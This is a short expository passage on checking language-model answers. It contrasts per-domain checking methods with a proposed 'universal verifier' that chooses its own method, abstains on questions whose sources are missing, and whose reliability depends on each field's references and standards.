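Current systems leave the choice of checking method to people. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* assigned a method to each set of questions in advance: exact text comparison for one set, a program for mathematics, tests for code, and a language model that compared medical and general-knowledge answers with a reference. A universal verifier would have to choose the method itself. Testers could give it a mixture of questions without labels, after removing the source that some of them need. The verifier should abstain on the questions with missing sources and pick the right method for the rest.

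The reliability of a system that passed would still depend largely on the sources and standards each field provided. A verifier that is safe in a hospital with an up-to-date drug reference might be unsafe in a hospital without one. The system could fairly be called universal if people in a new field only had to connect their sources and state their standards. If it also had to be retrained on labelled errors from each new field, it would effectively be a set of domain-specific verifiers.
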